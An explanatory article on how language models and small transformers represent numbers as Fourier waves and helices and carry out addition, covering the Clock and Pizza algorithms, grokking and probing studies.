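# Fourier features and helical number representations behind addition in pretrained language models

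## What does it mean to store a number as waves or as a helix?

Language models have no built-in number type. A model such as GPT-J or Llama turns the text "27" into a vector, a list of several thousand decimal values, and every later step works on such vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, have asked how this vector encodes the quantity 27 and how a model gets from the vectors for 27 and 48 to the answer 75.

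In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent numbers partly with components that rise and fall at regular intervals as the number grows, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They called these waves Fourier features. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined the waves with a component that grows steadily with the number, and called the resulting shape a generalized helix. They proposed that models add by moving around this helix, roughly as one adds hours on a clock face. This proposal is much more contested than the existence of the waves.

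### From "27+48=" to "75"

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units the model handles. The prompt "27+48=" becomes four tokens: 27, +, 48 and =. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, single-token numbers run from 0 to 361 in GPT-J, from 0 to 557 in Pythia-6.9B and from 0 to 999 in Llama-3.1-8B. They kept both operands, the numbers being added, between 0 and 99 so that every sum is also a single token and the model has to produce it in one step. With a short instruction before each problem, GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 possible problems right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

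*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-4B, which writes a sum one digit at a time from the left, so at each step it needs a single digit and the carry into it. The rest of this section is instead about numbers that fit in one token.

Each token starts out as a vector from a lookup table, its embedding. In GPT-J this vector has 4,096 entries. A stack of 28 layers then revises it, and each layer works by addition:

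vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and only attention can bring information about 27 and 48 to the equals sign. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) part of a layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, 16,384 per layer in GPT-J. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, passes it through a fixed curve, and adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by the result, back into the stream. Each of Llama's neurons instead takes two weighted sums, passes one through a curve, and multiplies the result by the other sum.

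The model predicts the answer at the last token, here the equals sign. It has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it takes the dot product of each one with the final state of the residual stream (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products). This gives the token's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. To answer 75, the layers have to produce a final state whose dot product with the output vector for 75 is larger than with those for 74 or 85.

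Researchers usually use activation patching to find which intermediate vectors carry the relevant information. For example, they run the model on 27+48= and store the residual stream at the token 27 after some layer. They then run it on 31+48=, whose answer is 79, but replace the vector at the token 31 with the stored one at the same layer. If the logit for 75 rises, the stored vector held information about the first operand that the rest of the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured this rise as the logit for the first prompt's answer with the patch minus its logit without the patch, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. They also ran a stricter test, inserting a vector computed from a formula fitted to the model's real vectors. If this vector restores the answer nearly as well as the real one, the formula has captured most of what matters for the task.

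### A number as a set of angles

A Fourier feature with period T is a pair of directions in a hidden vector along which the values follow

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

as the number n changes. Together the two values place n on a circle, at an angle of 2πn/T (or 360° × n/T), which is the phase of n. Moving up by one turns the point by 360°/T, and after T steps it is back where it began.

With T = 10, adding 1 moves a number 36° around the circle. The numbers 7, 27 and 107 all land at 252°, so the position on this circle gives only the units digit. Digits 3 and 7 have the same cosine, −0.31, so the sine is needed to distinguish them. Digits can be read from circles reliably enough that people have designed models to use this method. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes one such design, FoNE, which encodes a number in sines and cosines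 and recovers each decimal digit by comparing the output with the encodings of 0 to 9.

T = 2 is a special case. Each step is half a turn, so even numbers sit at 0° and odd numbers at 180°, and the circle reduces to two points that encode parity. The cosine is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd numbers, while the sine is zero at every whole number. For this reason, the sine term at period 2 was negligibly small when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to GPT-J's number vectors. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) drops the same term in its analysis of a network trained to multiply. In that network, parity and a period-5 circle together arrange the ten digits as a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other.

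The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 give the following phases for the running example.

| | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of 27 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 97.2° |
| Phase of 48 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 172.8° |
| Total | 180° | 360° | 540° | 270° |
| After removing full turns | 180° | 0° | 180° | 270° |
| Phase of 75 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 270° |

The last two rows always agree because the phase is proportional to the number. On the period-10 circle, 252° plus 288° is 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of the digit 5. Wrapping around drops the carry from the units place. The carry is kept on the period-100 circle, where 97.2° plus 172.8° is 270°, or three quarters of a turn, the position of 75.

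*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the same idea using remainders. Dividing 27 by 2, 5, 10 and 100 leaves 1, 2, 7 and 27, and dividing 48 leaves 0, 3, 8 and 48. Each circle independently adds its pair of remainders, wrapping around when the sum reaches the divisor, and the results 1, 0, 5 and 75 together represent the answer. Engineers use a similar scheme called a residue number system, but its divisors share no common factor, whereas here 2, 5 and 10 all divide 100.

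The residual stream adds vectors, but adding two vectors does not add their angles. On the period-10 circle, 27 has the coordinates (−0.31, −0.95) and 48 has (0.31, −0.95). Their sum is (0, −1.90), which points to 270°, halfway between the digits 7 and 8. The right answer is 5, at 180°. To add the angles, the network has to multiply the cosines and sines of one number by those of the other. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found small transformers doing this. Attention and the MLP neurons, with their nonlinear activations and gates, are the parts of a model that could compute something like these products.

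### How to look for waves

Nobody sees a period-10 wave by staring at 4,096 columns of decimals. The standard instrument is the discrete Fourier transform, applied along the list of number tokens. Write x(n) for the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1. Choose a period T, multiply each embedding by the value at n of a test wave with that period, and add up all N products. If the embeddings do not vary at that period, positive and negative products cancel. If they do, the products pile up. In symbols,

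F(1/T) = (1/√N) · Σ x(n) · exp(−2πi·n/T)

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the list and exp(−2πi·n/T) is shorthand for cos(2πn/T) − i·sin(2πn/T). The complex notation tests the cosine and the sine at once, so the result's size does not depend on where in its cycle the wave starts. The squared length of F(1/T), added up over all the entries of the vector, is the power at that period.

Suppose one entry of the embedding were exactly cos(2πn/10) for the thousand numbers n from 0 to 999. At T = 10, the products would add up to 500, which the factor 1/√1000 scales to about 15.8. At every other period the transform tests (1000, 500, 333.3 and so on down to 2), they would add up to zero. Real embeddings are messier, so *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a Fourier spike at period T as a visible peak in power there compared with neighbouring frequencies.

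Any list of a thousand values can be rebuilt exactly from enough sines and cosines, so the presence of waves is not in itself a discovery. The empirical finding is that much of the power is concentrated at a few periods, and that these are the ones a decimal system would suggest. Fu and colleagues report spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, and *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds wave-like number representations in six models from three families.

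Power at long periods is harder to interpret, because the Fourier transform of a straight line also has a lot of power there. Over a short stretch, a slow wave looks much like a steady climb. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they were wary of the slow components for their own reasons, and they chose T = 100 partly because its power was large and partly because human arithmetic uses base ten. The second reason is a sensible assumption, not something they found in the data.

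### The generalized helix

Larger numbers are also just larger, and no set of circles captures that. In the numbers from 0 to 99, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the direction along which GPT-J's vectors vary most follows n in close to a straight line. They therefore described the vector for a number n as

h(n) = C · B(n), with B(n) = (n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), …, cos(2πn/Tₖ), sin(2πn/Tₖ))

B(n) is a list of basis values: the number itself, then a cosine and a sine for each of k periods. Each column of the matrix C is the direction in the residual stream along which one of these values appears. The four periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 give nine basis values. The claim is that these nine account for most of the information about the number in a vector with 4,096 entries, at least for the purpose of addition.

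With a single period, the shape is an ordinary helix. As n rises, the point goes round a circle while moving along an axis. With T = 10, the helix makes one turn every ten numbers, so 37 lies directly above 27. With four periods, there are four such circles in different planes, all sharing one axis. This shape is called a "generalized" helix because it can't be drawn in three dimensions.

For 75 the nine values are

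B(75) = (75, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1)

and helix(75) is the vector that C builds from them. A model that has added 27 and 48 in the way Kantamneni and Tegmark propose would have something close to helix(75) in the residual stream at the equals sign.

### Reading the sum back off the circles

A set of angles is still not a token. The model has to turn it into a logit for every candidate answer, and the dot product does this rather neatly. When two arrows have length one, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. So if the output vector for a candidate c contains c's own position on each circle, the candidate's score is

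score(c) = cos(2π(c − 75)/2) + cos(2π(c − 75)/5) + cos(2π(c − 75)/10) + cos(2π(c − 75)/100)

Nanda and colleagues found this kind of rule, with other periods, in their small networks. Every wave peaks at the right answer, and the waves largely cancel elsewhere. For the running example, the rule gives the following.

| Candidate c | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
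| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 74 or 76 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 73 or 77 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 70 or 80 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 65 or 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In principle, the period-100 circle could be enough for answers below 100, since each of those numbers has its own place on it. Goodfire calls it something of an open question why models also use smaller circles, and suggests that large circles are imprecise. The table supports this. On the period-100 circle alone, 75 scores 1 and 74 scores 0.998, and even slight noise would hide a gap of 0.002. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this difficulty as locating the peak of a fairly flat curve. The smaller circles account for nearly all of the total gap of 2.88, with the period-10 circle adding 0.19, the period-5 circle 0.69 and the period-2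 circle 2.

A straight line, like a large circle, makes it hard to tell neighboring numbers apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an excellent R² of 0.997. They then added numbers along this line and took the nearest point as the answer. This method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%. An error that is tiny relative to the whole line is still large compared with the distance from 74 to 75.

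Zhou and colleagues show the same split between long and short waves in a real model, GPT-2-XL, which they fine-tuned on addition. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the model's final logits are enough to single out 108. The longest, with period 520, peaks slightly off 108 but raises the logits of numbers near it, and the short waves distinguish 108 from those numbers.

The short periods, however, cannot separate 75 from 65 or 85. Moving by 10 is a whole number of turns on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so only the period-100 circle gives 65 and 85 a lower score than 75. The difference is 0.19, about fifteen times smaller than the margin over 74. If noise causes a wrong answer, the most likely one is therefore 10 away. GPT-J's mistakes fit this well. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too small and 27.9% were exactly 10 too large.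 The simple score is the same for 65 and 85, so it cannot explain why more answers were 10 too small than 10 too large. They attribute this to a general bias in GPT-J's logits towards smaller numbers.

The score also weights every wave equally, which a trained model need not do. Giving the period-100 wave more weight would widen the margin over 65 and 85, as would adding more periods. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also recovered waves of period 20 and 50 from Llama-3.1-8B. The numbers 65 and 75 lie on opposite sides of a circle of period 20.

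### Why 175 looks the same as 75

Setting c = 175 also gives a score of 4, because 175 differs from 75 by 100, and 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100, so every cosine equals 1. These circles therefore cannot distinguish 75 from 175. Adding periods of 20 and 50 would not help, since they also divide 100. Two operands below 100 can add up to as much as 198, so a model that adds them needs some way to distinguish sums that differ by 100.

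One remedy is to add a wave with a longer period, such as 200. Moving by 100 is then half a turn around the circle, so the wave would raise 75 to 5 and lower 175 to 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed a period of 200 in how some of GPT-J's neurons raise and lower the logits of the numbers from 0 to 198, and they suggest that it may serve to separate 0–99 from 100–198.

The other remedy is the linear component. B(175) and B(75) differ only in the first of their nine entries, which is 175 in one and 75 in the other. The linear component's imprecision hardly matters here, because a value that is off by twenty or thirty still distinguishes 75 from 175. Suppose the linear component gives 75, and each candidate c loses 0.001 × (c − 75)² points. Then 175 would lose 10 points, 85 would lose 0.1, and 74 would lose 0.001. A dot product can compute this penalty, since (c − 75)² expands into a multiple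 of c × 75, a fixed offset for each candidate, and a constant that affects all candidates equally. This doesn't establish whether trained models do it this way. GPT-J may have a cruder cue available, because its number vectors jump abruptly at 100 along their main direction of variation, as though three-digit numbers occupied a separate region.

The confusion also occurs in practice. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August, and found evidence that it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and only then converts 14 into February. When they patched the relevant part of the residual stream from that question into an ordinary addition prompt, the probability of 14 rose, as expected, but so did the probability of 114, which was occasionally higher. They tentatively suggest that because sums involving months are always small, the model never needs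 to represent the hundreds place for them.

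## How do small transformers trained on modular addition add?

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. Clock arithmetic works this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are only p × p possible problems, so researchers can train a very small network from scratch, test it on every problem, and then study how it computes the answers. The proposal that language models add by moving around circles grew out of work on these networks.

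Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, argued that small networks generalize when their internal representations take on a structure that suits the task. For modular addition, this structure is often a ring, which appears when the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are projected onto the two directions along which they vary most. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, saw such rings in their own networks and credited the earlier observation to Liu and colleagues. The ring only stores the operands, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network computes with them.

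### A network that learns late

Nanda and colleagues' main network is a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and predicts (a + b) mod 113 at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the test pairs. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers had first reported this delayed jump, called grokking, a year earlier in small transformers.

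The network began using the waves well before its test performance jumped. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which waves the finished network used, they went back to earlier stages of training and deleted those waves from the logits. After about 1,400 passes, this began to hurt performance on the training pairs, so the network was already relying on the waves for pairs it had also memorized. Test performance stayed flat until about pass 9,400. The final improvement came while weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, was removing the memorized answers.

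*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, similarly describes grokking as a competition under weight decay between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient generalizing one. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a simpler network without attention that grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularization. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did need some form of regularization to grok.

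### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues called the method they found Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues later gave it the name that stuck, the Clock algorithm.

For a whole-number frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The number n then sits at the angle wn on a circle with period p/k. The main network used five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, with periods from 8.07 down to 2.17. Because 113 is prime, none of these periods is a whole number, and each circle has a separate place for each of the 113 numbers, unlike a circle of period 10. The network also needs no linear component, because only the remainder of the sum matters.

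The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The network then has to combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Plain vector addition cannot produce these products. On the period-10 circle, with 27 at (−0.31, −0.95) and 48 at (0.31, −0.95), the first identity gives −0.10 − 0.90 = −1 and the second gives −0.29 + 0.29 = 0. The point (−1, 0) lies at 180°, the position of the digit 5, which is the last digit of 27 + 48 = 75.

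For each candidate answer c, a third identity gives the score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This step needs no multiplication of one activation by another. For a given candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, and the output weights can simply contain them. Adding up the five frequencies, each with its own strength α, gives

logit(c) = Σ αₖ · cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

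This is the kind of score that singled out 75 in the earlier example, with different periods.

### Which steps the evidence covers

The first and last steps are visible in the weights. The Fourier transform of the embedding matrix has appreciable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those. For the last step, Nanda and colleagues multiplied together the matrices that lead from the MLP neurons to the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, reproduce the product with an error below 0.55% of its size.

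To check the middle step, they had to look at activations. If the MLP has computed cos(w(a + b)), then projecting its neuron activations onto the matching output direction should give a multiple of that wave across all pairs of operands. The predicted wave accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance in each of the ten directions.

The account of how the neurons do this was partly inferred. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explains over 85% of the variance. Two of the attention heads also approximately compute such products. This fits the trigonometric identities but doesn't explain how a layer of ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, produces the products. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this account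 left the MLP itself a black box.

The ablations test whether the network depends on the waves. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten output directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. The 70% drop is less informative than these increases because the original loss was only 0.00000024, too small for a further reduction to matter in practice, but it does suggest that the remaining frequencies contribute little except noise.

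### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained networks with p = 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with a variant whose attention is constant. An attention head normally multiplies the vector it copies from an operand by a weight that depends on the operands, which gives the network one way to form products. In the variant, every head gives both operands the same fixed weight, so the MLP receives only the average of the two operand vectors. This rules out the Clock algorithm as described above, but the variant still learned the task.

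The average turns out to be more useful than it looks. For 27 and 48 on the period-10 circle it points to 270° instead of 180°, but 270° is exactly half of 540°, the sum of the two angles. In general,

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The average therefore points at half the summed angle, and its length is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If that cosine is negative, the average points the opposite way, but doubling its angle turns the half-turn error into a full turn, which changes nothing. A network that can double the average's angle can thus recover the summed angle and add the two numbers.

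Doubling needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons provide easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t (the two never differ by more than 0.17). If the average vector has the coordinates (x, y), then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin(w(a + b))

For 27 and 48, x is 0 and y is −0.95, so the results are −0.95 and 0. This is an arrow of length 0.95 pointing to 180°, the digit 5. Trained networks use a more complicated combination of terms to the same effect. The final score for a candidate c is

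|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the length of the average. The name comes from the geometry. The averages lie inside the circle, like toppings on a pizza, and each answer owns a pair of opposite slices.

The extra factor also weakens the algorithm when two numbers lie opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. On the period-10 circle, 2 is opposite 7 and 3 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the center, even though 2 + 7 ends in 9 and 3 + 8 ends in 1. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still average to a point so close to the center that a little noise can obscure its direction.

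Several frequencies help because two inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the constant-attention network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of problems right, and its failures were concentrated at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The standard transformer got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

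They also found that each main circle in the constant-attention network had a companion with twice the frequency. Doubling the frequency puts opposite points in the same place. For the digits 2 and 7, the companion circle has period 5 and both digits sit at 144°, so their average has full length. This angle is half a turn from 324°, the position of 9 on the original circle, and a minus sign in the output weights corrects the difference. It is less clear how much the companions matter. Zhong and colleagues judged that they do not contribute significantly to the final predictions, whereas Yip and colleagues argue that they compensate for the failures on opposite operands and make the logits of supposed Pizza networks look more like the Clock's.

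### Telling the two circuits apart

Both circuits can reach perfect accuracy, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues devised two measures that can.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two vectors, which are the directions each vector would have to move to raise the logit fastest. The Clock algorithm multiplies the vectors together, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and the two gradients generally differ. The Pizza algorithm uses only their sum, so the two gradients are the same. Gradient symmetricity was 99.4% in the constant-attention network and 33.4% in the standard transformer.

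Distance irrelevance is based on the Pizza algorithm's extra factor, which depends on a − b. It is the variation in the correct answer's logit among problems with the same a − b, averaged across all values of a − b and divided by the variation over all problems. A low value means that a − b largely determines the logit, which points to the Pizza algorithm. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

Fitting the two formulas directly led to the same conclusion. With one circle isolated in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. A formula can therefore explain three quarters of the variance in a network that uses a different algorithm, so a good fit is stronger evidence when a rival formula fits worse. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues obtained with Clock terms in their own network is respectable, but they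 had no Pizza formula to compare it with.

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions to see what determines which circuit a network learns. Networks learned the Pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the Clock when it was mostly learned, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock. The proposed explanation is that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention, which still multiplies each vector by a single number. Some networks near the transition may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

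These findings apply only to networks whose embeddings form circles, and many did not. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circularity, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later study. The findings may also not carry over to pretrained language models, which have dozens of layers, because circles became rarer with depth in these experiments.

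### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every possible input to check that it doubles angles. Yip and colleagues used the phases of the neurons to explain why it does.

In a Pizza network, a neuron of frequency w responds most strongly when the average vector points in a particular direction. Ignoring the vector's length, the neuron's output is ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)], where φ is its phase. Its effect on the logit of candidate c varies as cos(wc + ψ), where ψ is a second phase. In the trained network, ψ was almost exactly twice φ (R² above 0.99), and the phases φ were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

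With very many neurons, the sum over all of them becomes an integral over φ:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. The identity holds because cutting off the negative half of a cosine creates new waves, among them one at double the frequency. The output phase of 2φ picks out that wave, and all the others cancel over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score for candidate c.

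The MLP has only 512 neurons, so it approximates the integral with rectangles, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. They also derived a limit on the approximation error from the weights alone, without running the network on all inputs. This limit makes the explanation stronger than a good fit alone would, but it covers the constant-attention networks and not the standard transformer.

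### Why training finds waves

Gromov showed that one can write down the weights of such a network by hand. His network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. If a neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, squaring the sum gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½·cos 2A + ½·cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

where A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂. The term cos(A + B) is the wanted one. If the neuron's output wave has the phase φ₁ + φ₂, this term lines up across all neurons, while the unwanted terms keep random phases and mostly cancel. Gradient descent arrived at nearly the same solution by itself. Yip and colleagues accept that the learned weights are close to single waves but think that this falls short of proving that the trained networks use the formula.

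*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gave one reason why training would produce such a solution rather than another. The margin is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest wrong logit, relative to the size of the weights. The paper's theorem, as restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), covers networks of Gromov's type with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. In any such network with the largest possible margin, every neuron is a wave of a single frequency with matching phases, and every available frequency occurs. A bias toward large margins would therefore be enough to produce waves. The theory uses a squared activation for convenience. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also uses it for the mathematics, but uses ReLU for most experiments.

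For p = 113 the theorem calls for all 56 frequencies, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a few are usually enough. If frequencies are drawn at random, the number needed for a clear gap between the right answer and the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six frequencies at p = 113 give the right answer a lead of a tenth of the maximum score over every other answer, with a probability of at least 90%. A modulus ten times larger needs about two more frequencies. In their experiments, networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings used all frequencies. Adding either trainable embeddings or more layers reduced the number to a handful, and they say they don't know why.

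### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues also argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from several of its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but each neuron still fires only for answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and the overlap between neurons of different frequencies identifies one answer. This description fits every architecture they trained, but it is general enough that a Clock network and a Pizza network could both satisfy it while computing the overlap in different ways.

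Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They examined the inputs to the first-layer neurons in hundreds of networks, and in two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labeled Clock and one Pizza. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance within a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the points filled a disc, as the vector sum of the operands would.

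Their appendix complicates this. When they recomputed Zhong and colleagues' two measures, the standard and constant-attention networks still differed significantly on average, especially in gradient symmetricity. Some first-layer neurons in the standard transformer also received a wave in a + b, so attention had already done a little of the multiplying. The evidence seems good against the simplest picture of the Clock, in which attention does all of the multiplying. The evidence is weaker against the looser claim that standard transformers produce logits that hardly depend on a − b.

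The two observations are compatible, as an exact identity in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) makes clear. Write A and B for the operands' angles, let C₁ = cos A + cos B and S₁ = sin A + sin B, and let C₂ = cos 2A + cos 2B be the same sum at twice the frequency. Then

cos(A + B) = ½(C₁² − S₁² − C₂)

For the digits 2 and 7, C₁ and S₁ are both zero, but C₂ is −1.62, and the formula still returns the correct 0.81. The identity comes from a hand-built network, so it doesn't establish what trained networks do. It does show that a network can start from the vector sum, as the Pizza algorithm does, and end with the Clock's logits. You can't tell from those logits alone how the network computed them.

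## Do number tokens in pretrained models carry periodic components?

Circles suited the small networks' task because its sums wrap around at p. A pretrained language model learns from ordinary text, where 100 follows 99 and nothing wraps around. Researchers have looked for periodic components in such models by computing the spectrum of the number vectors and by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict a number or its remainder from the number's vector.

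### Peaks at 2, 2.5, 5 and 10

GPT-2-XL's tokenizer has a single token for each number from 0 to 520. Zhou and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to these 521 embeddings and found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They label the plotted spectrum as coming from a copy they had fine-tuned on addition, but they found similar spectra in other pretrained models, so fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause. When they trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on addition alone, its embeddings had no such peaks, so the Fourier analysis doesn't create them either.

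A wave with period 2.5 completes two cycles every five whole numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder after division by 5. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The peaks therefore fit a simpler description, in which the vectors encode the last digit. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* notes that Levy and Geva could read that digit from hidden vectors with high accuracy.

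The vectors for the ten digits probably have some arrangement relative to one another, because period 3.33 is not among the peaks in the spectrum of GPT-2-XL's embeddings. If the vectors were unrelated, that period would on average have as much power as period 5 or 2.5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark analyzed GPT-J's number vectors after the first layer rather than the embeddings, because earlier work had found that this layer matters for numerical tasks. The Fourier spectrum of the vectors for 360 numbers had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The distance and cosine similarity between two numbers' vectors also rose and fell periodically. Along one direction, the vectors changed almost linearly with the number, but only up to 99.

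They chose 360 because it has many divisors, and they warn that the spectrum is sensitive to how many numbers are included. This is because a Fourier transform of N numbers only measures periods of N/k, where k is a whole number. With N = 360, setting k to 180, 72 and 36 gives periods of exactly 2, 5 and 10, but with N = 361 the nearest periods are 2.006, 5.014 and 10.028.

This matters most for parity. Over 361 numbers, a wave with period 2.006 drifts half a cycle out of step with the alternation of even and odd, so the products partly cancel. The magnitude falls to about 64% of its full value, and the rest leaks into neighbouring periods. The drift is only a fifth of a cycle at period 5, where the peak keeps about 94% of its height, and at period 10 it keeps about 98%. The same model can therefore show a sharp spike at T = 2 with 360 numbers but only a lower, broader peak beside it with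 361, because the transform then has no entry for T = 2.

Zhou and colleagues would have had the same problem with 521 numbers, but they defined their waves with periods of 520/k, which include exactly 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. This gives 0 and 520 the same phase on every wave, but that hardly matters in a list this long.

### Recovering a number from its embedding

A spectrum describes all the numbers together, so it doesn't show whether the vector for 42 contains enough information to identify 42. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, using models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which all have one token for each number from 0 to 999.

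An ordinary classifier won't work here. Each model has only one vector for 42, so a classifier that has to recognize 42 in the test can't have seen an example of it in training. The probe therefore needs some prior idea of how numbers relate to one another. The best one gives each candidate number n the score

score(n) = (W_out · s(n)) · (W_in · x)

where x is the embedding and s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines evaluated at n. The matrix W_in compresses the embedding to 100 values, W_out converts the waves to the same 100 values, and the candidate with the highest dot product wins. Training adjusts only the two matrices. Because s(n) is known for every number, the probe can also score numbers that it has never seen.

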